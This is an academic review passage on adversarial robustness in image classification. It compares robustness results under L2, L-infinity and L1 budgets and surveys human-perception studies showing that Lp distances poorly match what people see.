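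*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results from earlier work that suggest how much this can affect a score. A ConvNeXt-L model trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels had a robust accuracy of 57.7% under L-infinity 4/255 and 47.0% under L2 2 when evaluated at that size. At 336 by 336 pixels, it reached 59.4% and 56.2%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 1.2 points, so the larger size helped the model a little even without an attack. But the much bigger gain under L2 is what one would expect when the same budget has to cover 2.25 times as many values.

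Both L2 and L-infinity distances depend on the pixel scale. If a program stores brightness from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, every distance doubles, so an L-infinity distance of 8/255 becomes 16/255 and an L2 distance of 0.5 becomes 1. Many programs standardise images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an L-infinity distance of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.125. If the standard deviation differs by colour, a single L-infinity limit on the standardised values allows larger changes to some colours than to others in the original image.

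One early result is hard to convert for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues raised a CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 87.15% with a budget of 0.1, but they used images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing. If the preprocessing only rescaled values that originally had a standard deviation of 0.25, the budget corresponds to 0.05 on the original scale, or about 13 levels. If it also mixed the values of different pixels, there is no single conversion factor.

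### The best results at the usual budgets

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each of the three usual budgets. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best undefended classifier, unaltered images |
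|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three are versions of a defence called MeanSparse, and the leaderboard's newest models date from 2024. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues had already reached 71.0% with a much larger model of about a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion web images. That model labels 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% in 2026, about three points below the MeanSparse model.

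Defended models are still less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of the same or a similar design. Bunzel found that the loss averaged 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models defended at L-infinity 8/255, 8.5 points for ImageNet models at 4/255, and 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models at L2 0.5. He attributes the smaller loss under L2 to the weaker budget. The weaker budget probably also explains the higher robust accuracy at L2 0.5, so that result does not mean L2 attacks are generally easier to resist.

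Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. The top model on the L-infinity leaderboard in March 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, about nine points below the best in the table. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. They reached 74% robust accuracy with 300 million synthetic training images, and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. Approaching that limit with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

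### Does training against one norm protect against the other?

Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks also gives substantial protection against L2 attacks. The table shows models trained only against L-infinity attacks and tested under both norms. The CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and the ImageNet budgets are 4/255 and 2. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Huang and colleagues.

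| Dataset and model | Synthetic or extra training images | Robust accuracy, L-infinity | Robust accuracy, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | none | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 43.54% |
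| ImageNet, ViT-g/14 | over 1 billion | 71.0% | 70.4% |

An undefended model would do much worse. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a mean L2 distance of 0.17 for the easiest target. With that mean, at most about a third of the images could have needed a distance above 0.5.

The protection is incomplete. The WideResNet-70-16 scored 69.78% under L2, compared with 87.28% for the best model on the L2 leaderboard. This 17.5-point gap is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the training norm because the models also differ in other ways. Improving L-infinity robustness can also reduce L2 robustness. Adding synthetic images to ViT-B/16's training data raised its L-infinity accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered its L2 accuracy by 2.5. With the same number of synthetic images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B were almost equally robust under L-infinity but seven points apart under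 L2.

Protection is weaker still against L1 attacks, which can concentrate large changes on a few values. The ViT-g/14 model reached 46.7% accuracy under an L1 budget of 75. This was a record for a model trained only under L-infinity, but over 23 points below the model's accuracy under the other two norms.

A defender who expects attacks under several norms needs to know the union accuracy, which is the share of images that withstand all of them. It cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm, as *S2O* (2026) notes, but it can be far lower. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 70% under L-infinity and 60% under L2. If every image that fails under L-infinity also fails under L2, the union accuracy is 60%. If no image fails under both, 30% fail under L-infinity and another 40% fail under L2, so only 30% withstand both. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm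 Training* (2024) uses the same reasoning to show that union accuracy can fall to zero. *Auto-ART* recommends testing under several norms to expose such failures.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained models directly for union accuracy. Their method attacks each training image under two norms and trains the model on whichever version has the higher loss. It also pushes the model to give similar predictions for both versions. The best union accuracy under L1, L2 and L-infinity was 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. They developed the method after seeing that a model trained against L-infinity attacks lost much of its L-infinity robustness within one pass through the data when they trained it further on L1 attacks.

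Union accuracy also depends on how researchers pair the budgets. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and Singh combined L-infinity 8/255 with L2 0.5. *S2O* reports results for two pairs, L-infinity 2/255 with L2 0.5 and L-infinity 8/255 with L2 1.5. Changing every value by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.43, and changing every value by 8/255 gives 1.74, so both *S2O* pairs have an L2 budget close to the L2 distance of the largest change their L-infinity budget allows. Jiang and Singh's L2 budget is less than a third of 1.74, which makes the L2 part of their test comparatively easy.

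## Can people notice changes within these budgets, or be misled by them?

People can notice some changes within the usual budgets, and a few of those changes alter what people think a picture shows. Experiments near these budgets have conflicting results, partly because their participants did different tasks.

To test whether a change is invisible, an experiment must let participants compare the altered image with the original. Showing the altered image alone tests whether it looks suspicious, and asking people what it depicts tests only whether the change preserves the label.

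### How far can a photograph change before people notice?

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used Lp norms. None of the 27 gave evidence that the norms match what people see. Sen and colleagues then tested whether they do by measuring the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change in a given direction that an average observer detects.

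They used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. For each photograph they prepared ten patterns of change that a participant could strengthen or weaken. Two patterns came from attacks on the Inception v3 classifier, one with the fast gradient sign method and one with PGD. The other eight changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, lightening dark values and darkening light ones. These sets ranged from a single colour value in one pixel to the whole picture.

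Participants began with the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern one step at a time. They could step back to the original at any time, and they submitted the image when it first looked different. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the results of 42, excluding anyone who responded too early or too late in any of four check trials, in which a photograph suddenly became noisy.

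If a distance measure matched human vision, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would be the same distance from the original. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest, so an ideal measure would give a ratio of 1. Using the median response for each direction, they found L2 ratios of 143 for the panda, 96 for the macaw and 90 for the cat, and L-infinity ratios of about 14 for all three. Testing more directions could not have lowered these ratios.

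The directions that change a single value inflate the L2 ratios. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one value by 35 levels gives an L2 distance of 0.14, while changing every value in the picture by 9.5 levels gives 19.3. In just over half of the single-value trials, participants saw no difference even at the maximum of 128 levels and gave up. The median calculation left out these trials, and including them would put the median single-value threshold above 128 levels. If the panda was typical of the three photographs, its L2 ratio would then fall from 143 to about 40 or less. Without the single-value directions, the ratio would still be at least 9.

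For L-infinity, leaving out the trials in which people never noticed the change has the opposite effect and makes the ratio too small. People notice a change to a single value only when it is very large, so these directions have the largest just-noticeable L-infinity distances, and leaving out those trials underestimates them. Sen and colleagues also tried counting those trials and using the first quartile instead of the median, which gave ratios of 17 to 24 for L-infinity and 46 to 163 for L2.

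An earlier version of the paper, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), gives median thresholds for several directions. The table shows some of them and the L2 distance each implies.

| Photograph | Values changed | Change when noticed, in levels | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | whole picture, fast gradient sign method | 4 | 8.1 |
| Panda | whole picture, equal lightening or darkening | 9.5 | 19.3 |
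| Panda | central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 | 2.1 |
| Cat | central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 | 8.2 |
| Cat | central box of 8 by 12 pixels, all three colours | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 | 4.1 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 2.5 |

The two patterns of red values on the cat are evidence against every Lp norm. Both patterns change 288 values by equal amounts, so at equal strength they have the same norm for any p. But the median participant noticed the changes around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered changes only at 62, so no Lp norm could put both thresholds at the same distance. The panda results also fit the norms poorly, because people noticed a change to the central square sooner than the same kind of change to the whole picture.

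Sen and colleagues show with two cases that an L-infinity budget of 8 levels can allow changes that people notice and exclude changes that they do not. Participants noticed the fast gradient sign attack on the panda at 4 levels, which is within the budget. The typical participant did not notice the small coloured box on the cat until 35 levels, although Inception v3 changed its label to "lynx" from 20 levels onwards. A defender who tests only changes within the budget will therefore miss this unnoticed attack at 20 to 34 levels.

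The usual ImageNet L2 budget of 2 handles these two cases better. It allows the box on the cat at 20 levels, which has an L2 distance of only 1.3, and excludes the panda attack at 4 levels, which has a distance of 8.1. Every threshold in the table is above 2, though sometimes only slightly. But the budget would also let an attacker turn one black pixel white, which some people would notice.

This procedure makes it hard for a change to go unnoticed, because participants knew a change was coming and could return to the original. But three photographs are a small sample, and participants used their own screens, which may have differed in brightness and size.

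*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests whether people notice an attack that alters photographs of people to stop image generators from learning to imitate them. Twenty-six volunteers looked at pairs of original and altered photographs side by side and said which was altered, or that both were the same. With a budget of 4 levels, 65% of their answers were wrong. The paper calls this chance performance, since choosing randomly among the three answers would be wrong 67% of the time.

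That interpretation is doubtful because the answer "both are the same" was always wrong. Volunteers who saw no difference and said so would have been wrong every time, so an invisible change could have produced an error rate near 100%. The 35% of correct answers may have come from guessing or from seeing a difference, and the error rate alone can't distinguish the two.

### Would anyone suspect an altered image without the original?

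Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels. Each participant saw 50 images, one at a time, and judged whether each had been altered. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and after attacks with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

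Participants did poorly at identifying altered images at 1 and 2 levels, but they identified a majority at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8 levels may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

Several features of the experiment made detection easier than it would be in ordinary life. Participants first saw examples of unaltered, slightly altered and heavily altered images, so they knew what to look for. Four in five of the test images were altered, which favored participants inclined to answer "altered". Participants also saw all five versions of each photograph, so they could sometimes compare an image with their memory of another version.

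*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates for M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels.

At the same budget of 8 levels, people caught over 80% of the altered images in one experiment and 27.4% in the other. The experiments used different attacks, pictures, practice examples and proportions of altered images, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Detection rates are also hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. If people wrongly flagged a quarter of clean images, flagging 27.4% of altered ones would be barely better than guessing.

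The same paper also compares four attacks at a budget of 16 levels. Ten participants saw ten images from each attack and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% each from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. All 40 images were altered and participants had to choose half, so the percentages show which attacks were more noticeable, not how often people would detect them. Still, the differences are large because the L-infinity budget limits the size of each change but not the pattern of changes, and some patterns are much easier to see.

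In both papers, participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for signs of it. The results therefore probably overstate how often someone would become suspicious unprompted.

### Do people still give the altered image the same label?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, recruited 399 people online to label small images. They ran separate experiments for L0, L2 and L-infinity distance, each with three groups. The first group labelled the original images. The second labelled ordinary adversarial examples, which fooled a network but which the researchers expected people to label correctly. The third labelled images built to mislead both people and the network.

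Each participant saw 25 images, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The images were so small that Sharif and colleagues displayed each one at three sizes. Participants took about six minutes on average.

The L2 and L-infinity experiments each used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 99 participants. Sharif and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and gave the ordinary and misleading images the same distance budget. To make the two kinds look different, they steered the ordinary images towards a high score on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, and the misleading images towards a low one. The table shows how often people chose the correct label, with their average confidence in brackets.

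| Images | L2 distance of 6 | L-infinity budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 93% (4.31) | 91% (4.45) |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 89% (4.37) | 79% (3.98) |
| Images built to mislead people too | 57% (2.97) | 36% (3.04) |

At an L2 distance of 6, the ordinary attacks did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but the misleading images reduced it by 36 percentage points. Both kinds were the same distance from the originals, so distance alone did not determine whether people still chose the original label. Under L-infinity, even the ordinary attacks caused significantly more errors.

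The L0 experiment gave the most extreme result. Participants labelled 95% of original MNIST digits correctly, but only 3% of digits that a researcher had edited by hand. The edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average. Participants still labelled 97% of ordinary adversarial examples correctly, although these changed 4.9% of the pixels on average.

People who cannot recognise an image may still guess its label correctly. With ten options, a random guess is right 10% of the time, so *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to a similar labelling task. Sharif and colleagues do not describe such an option, and some of the 36% of correct answers under L-infinity were presumably guesses.

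The CIFAR-10 budgets in these experiments are much larger than today's. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual budget of 0.5, and if spread evenly would change every pixel value by about 28 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows changes of up to 25.5 levels, about three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 distance themselves because they found no published limit for imperceptible changes. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to images on a wider pixel scale.

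The experiments therefore show that people can mislabel images changed within an L2 budget of 6 or an L-infinity budget of 0.1. They do not show that this happens within the smaller budgets of 0.5 and 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. They add that lower thresholds might also stop ordinary attacks from working, but later attacks have succeeded against many models within the smaller budgets.

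Sharif and colleagues called their ordinary adversarial examples "imperceptible", but labelling accuracy cannot show that they were. The 89% accuracy shows that people still labelled most of the L2 examples correctly, but they may also have seen that something was wrong with the images. Changes averaging 28 levels are far above most of the thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured for large areas of a photograph.

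### Labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how people label images attacked within an L-infinity budget of 8 levels. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. They worked at their own pace over several days, choosing from ten labels and rating their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

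Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the full test set. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the model, such as seeing a dog in an attacked picture of a horse.

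So even changes within the usual L-infinity budget can alter an image's correct label. This lowers robustness scores, because a model is marked wrong for not giving the original label even when people would reject that label too. Excluding these images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' higher estimate, that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, is less direct. It comes from an estimated human accuracy of 90.5% on the whole attacked test set, which assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right. People also mislabelled some of the originals, but their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack accounts for well over half of the errors but not all of them.

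The study is also limited because all three people belonged to the research team and the pictures contain only 32 by 32 pixels, so a small change can hide much of the detail that identifies an object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs can mislead people, especially when the attacker used a robust network to make them. The same budget may therefore preserve nearly every label when the target is an ordinary network, but not when it is a very robust one.

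Neither labelling study tested CIFAR-10 at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation of 8 levels can far exceed that budget, so the errors that Bartoldson and colleagues found may not occur within it.

### Can a perturbation influence people without changing the label?

A perturbation might affect what people see without changing their final answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* looked for such effects by showing 38 participants ImageNet photographs for only 63 to 71 milliseconds each. A series of high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph, and participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

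The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, with an L-infinity size of 32 levels, eight times the usual ImageNet budget. They made the changes large enough to notice but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still label the photograph correctly. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the photograph.

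Participants' error rates were, on average, roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright version. The researchers also ran trials in which both labels were wrong. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. At 40 levels, participants chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which suggests that the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

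In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) point out a remaining problem with the brief-viewing experiment: a large perturbation might have covered parts of the picture that people need to identify the object, while its upside-down version left those parts visible. When they repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people mislabelled 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore accept that hidden detail may explain some of the original effect.

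Forced-choice experiments can also exaggerate how much people agree with networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels networks gave many adversarial images, including television static and collages. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few labels available. With better controls, agreement fell close to chance. Many of these images were not photographs with small perturbations, but forced choices can exaggerate agreement on those too.

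Veerabadran and colleagues designed another task to avoid these problems and test smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit and L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. For instance, they might perturb one version of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they were not simply picking whichever image looked more damaged.

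At a budget of 2 levels, 52% of the choices made by 389 participants matched the perturbation, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was statistically reliable and grew with the budget, but it was tiny compared with the effect on networks. At the same budget, a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose the matching image 85.3% of the time.

The result is evidence that changes within very small budgets are not strictly invisible, since people could not have favoured the matching image if the two versions had looked identical. However, each version could differ from the original by up to 2 levels, so the two could differ from each other by up to 4. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked which image looked more like a cat, not whether participants could see a difference, so people may have responded to changes they did not consciously notice.

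When people labeled single images, they made few errors even with perturbations of 16 levels, twice the budget at which Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images. This could be because the photographs were 256 by 256 pixels, eight times as wide as CIFAR-10 pictures, or because Veerabadran and colleagues did not attack a network trained for extreme robustness.

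## Why do the norms disagree with human vision?

The Lp norms disagree with human vision because they measure how large the pixel changes are but not how those changes are arranged. Rearranging a perturbation's changes among the pixels, or flipping the sign of any of them, leaves every Lp norm the same.

Suppose an attacker alters a row of eight pixels in a plain grey area. The table gives two ways to do it, in levels on the 0–255 scale.

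| Perturbation | Change to each pixel | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual shading | −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Speckle | 3, −4, 2, −1, 4, −3, 1, −2 | 7.7 | 4 | 7 |

The first perturbation makes the grey slightly lighter from left to right. The second applies the same eight changes in a different order, so neighbouring pixels differ by up to seven levels.

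The signs of the changes matter just as much. There are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, ways to raise or lower every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by exactly eight levels, and they all have an L2 norm of 1.74. One lightens the whole picture evenly, while nearly all the others add coloured static.

The norms also don't depend on the original image. A given pattern has the same size whether the attacker adds it to a face or to foliage.

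### The case against mean squared error

Image engineers raised these objections before the work on adversarial examples in neural networks began. Their usual measure was mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, argue that anyone who judges image quality by MSE, or by any Lp norm, assumes that the order of the pixels, the signs of the errors, and the relationship between the error and the picture don't matter, and that every pixel is equally important.

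They give a counterexample to each. For the signs of the changes, they added 20 levels to every pixel of a photograph, then made a second version in which each pixel randomly gained or lost 20. Both versions have an MSE of 400, but the first is only lighter, while the second is covered in noise. For pixel order, they added noise to a photograph, then rearranged the pixels of both the original and the noisy version by their brightness in the original. The distance between the two stayed the same, but the noise was much more obvious against the smooth, sorted picture.

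To test the third assumption, they added the same error pattern to two photographs. The pattern was perfectly correlated with the first photograph, so it mainly changed the contrast there. It distorted the second photograph much more visibly. Finally, they added equally strong noise across a picture. The noise looked severe on a face and negligible in textured areas.

Wang and Bovik also altered a portrait of Einstein in several ways. Versions with higher contrast, added noise, blur or heavy compression all had an MSE between 306 and 313, although their quality obviously differed. Slightly shifted or rotated versions had an MSE of 577 to 873 and looked almost as good as the original.

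These are illustrations rather than experiments with participants, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that equal distance doesn't mean equal visibility. However, an MSE of 309 corresponds to a typical change of about 18 levels, more than twice the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10. To predict whether people can see smaller changes, we need measurements of the faintest patterns they can detect.

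### Coarse and fine patterns

Vision researchers describe a striped pattern by its spatial frequency, the number of times it repeats in one degree of the visual field. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of the lowest contrast that people can detect. People are most sensitive to light and dark stripes at intermediate frequencies, and less sensitive to broader or finer ones. For stripes that differ only in colour, sensitivity is highest when the stripes are broad and falls as they get finer.

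Human vision is more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others. Wang and Bovik point out that the L2 norm has the same value whether one adds up the squared changes pixel by pixel or frequency by frequency, so it counts every frequency equally. It therefore overstates the visibility of very gradual shading and very fine speckle, and understates the visibility of patterns in between. For colour, it overstates the visibility of fine speckle and understates that of a broad tint.

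The difference can be large. On a screen with 120 pixels per degree, stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 60 cycles per degree, nearly twice the highest in the studies that Ashraf and colleagues combined. Stripes 15 pixels wide have a frequency of 4 cycles per degree, in the intermediate range. If both patterns raise and lower pixels by four levels, they have the same L2 norm and the same L-infinity norm.

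Frequency also depends on how people view the image. Displaying a picture at twice the size halves the frequency of every pattern in it but doesn't change the pixel values, so the norms stay the same. A perturbation can therefore be invisible on one screen and visible on another.

### Dark and bright backgrounds

In bright conditions, the smallest visible change in light grows in proportion to the background light, and in dim conditions it grows with the square root. Image files complicate this, because one level near black represents a much smaller change in light than one level near white. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use a formula that gives the just-noticeable difference directly in levels. If I is the brightest value among a pixel and its eight neighbours, the threshold is

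17 × (1 − √(I/127)) + 3 when I is at most 127

3 × (I − 127)/128 + 3 when I is above 127

This formula gives a visibility threshold of 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. A change of eight levels is therefore hidden only where I is below about 63, and on mid-grey it is nearly three times the threshold. A change of four levels exceeds the threshold where I is between about 113 and 169.

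An L-infinity budget sets the same limit on the change to every pixel, so it is too strict in deep shadow, where changes are harder to see, and too loose on mid-grey. The exact thresholds of visibility depend on the screen and the room's lighting. The norm also doesn't account for texture, which can hide much larger changes.

### Texture and alignment

Texture hides patterns that resemble it, an effect known as masking. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise earlier experiments in which people looked for a faint striped patch in photographs of natural scenes. The weakest patch they could detect followed a simple rule:

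threshold ∝ L × C × S

L is the background's brightness, C is its contrast, and S measures how closely its mix of frequencies and orientations matches the patch. The researchers measured the patch's strength by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, with pixel values on a scale proportional to light. If the background has twice the contrast, the patch needs twice the L2 norm to be visible. Zhang and colleagues used backgrounds with S values of 0.18 and 0.38, near the two ends of the natural range. By the rule, this difference alone would roughly double the threshold.

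L2 and L-infinity distance both overstate how visible changes are in foliage and understate how visible they are on skin or clear sky. The even grain that an L-infinity attack adds should be easiest to see in plain areas. An illustration in *GreedyFool* shows a block of three by three pixels changed by 100 levels, which is easy to spot in a smooth area but hard to make out in a textured one.

In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that three observers detected the patch more easily when its light and dark stripes lined up with similar light and dark areas in the background than when they were opposed. Reversing the sign of a perturbation can therefore change how visible it is, even though every Lp norm stays the same.

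### Red, green and blue

People are most sensitive to changes in green, then red, then blue. A standard formula for converting colour to grey gives green a weight of 0.587, red 0.299 and blue 0.114. Raising a pixel's green value by eight levels raises its grey value by 4.7 levels, but the same change in blue raises it by only 0.9. The L2 and L-infinity norms weight the three colours equally, so they overstate blue changes relative to green ones.

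These weights describe brightness, not hue, and the visibility of a colour change also depends on the starting colour. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) drew crosses on a pure blue background, changing one colour value by 0.2 for each. They measured each cross's distance from the background in CIELAB, a colour system designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences. One cross was at a distance of 3.04 and another at 17.23, although both changes are the same size in every Lp norm.

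### Rotations and shifts

Images can also look alike when they are far apart in L2 and L-infinity distance. Sharif and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10 pictures of a dog and a horse that earlier researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Each altered picture was at least 15.83 from its original in L2 distance and 0.87 in L-infinity distance. These distances are 32 and 28 times the usual limits on adversarial changes, but people would still see a dog and a horse.

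A sharp edge shows why the distances are so large. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, moving the whole picture one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, which changes 96 colour values by 1 each. The L2 distance is √96, or 9.8, and the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. Even if the halves are similar greys of 0.4 and 0.6, the distances are 1.96 and 0.2, well above the usual budgets of 0.5 and 0.031. In general, the L-infinity distance of a one-pixel shift is the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in the direction of the shift.

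In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how classifiers handle rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width and height, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the classifier labeled every version correctly.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, worst rotation and shift |
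|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training under L-infinity gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network much more vulnerable to them. Exact gradients helped the attacker little. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a gradient attack on the angle and shift left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%. The gradient attack gets stuck because the loss has many poor local maxima as the angle and position vary.

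A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so these results concern changes that preserve the label, not invisible ones. Some of the distance comes from the black pixels that Engstrom and colleagues used to fill the empty corners. A one-pixel shift mostly avoids both problems. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested such shifts on DINOv2, a large vision model, by checking whether a shifted photograph still matched the same image in a collection. When an adversary could choose the direction of the shift, the match stayed the same for less than 63% of photographs.

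### When a small change alters the true label

Small distances don't guarantee that two images mean the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In an invariance-based adversarial example, as they call it, people's label changes and the model's answer stays the same. If O(x) is the label that people give, an altered image x′ has to meet three conditions:

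C(x′) = C(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

People must also recognise x′ as another class, so an unreadable image doesn't count. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust model still classifies it as a 3.

To find such images, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest digit with a different label, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

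| How the researchers altered the digit | L-infinity budget of 0.3 | L-infinity budget of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic search | 21% | 37% |
| Editing by hand | 26% | 88% |

They then tested a defended model proven to give at least 87% of MNIST test digits their original labels under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. Of the 100 digits from the automatic search, the model gave 96% their original label but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images where that label has become wrong.

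Adversarial training with a large budget can teach a model to ignore changes that matter to people. It penalises the model for changing its answer anywhere within the budget, so if a 3 can become a 5 within that distance, the model learns to label the 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger budgets increased robust accuracy as usually measured, but the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

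Such a model can still score well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains only centred, upright digits. The training set may have no 5 close enough to a 3 to expose the mistake. The model can also rely on features that are hard to disturb but have little to do with a digit's identity. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to 8s in general. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images improved agreement with people, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

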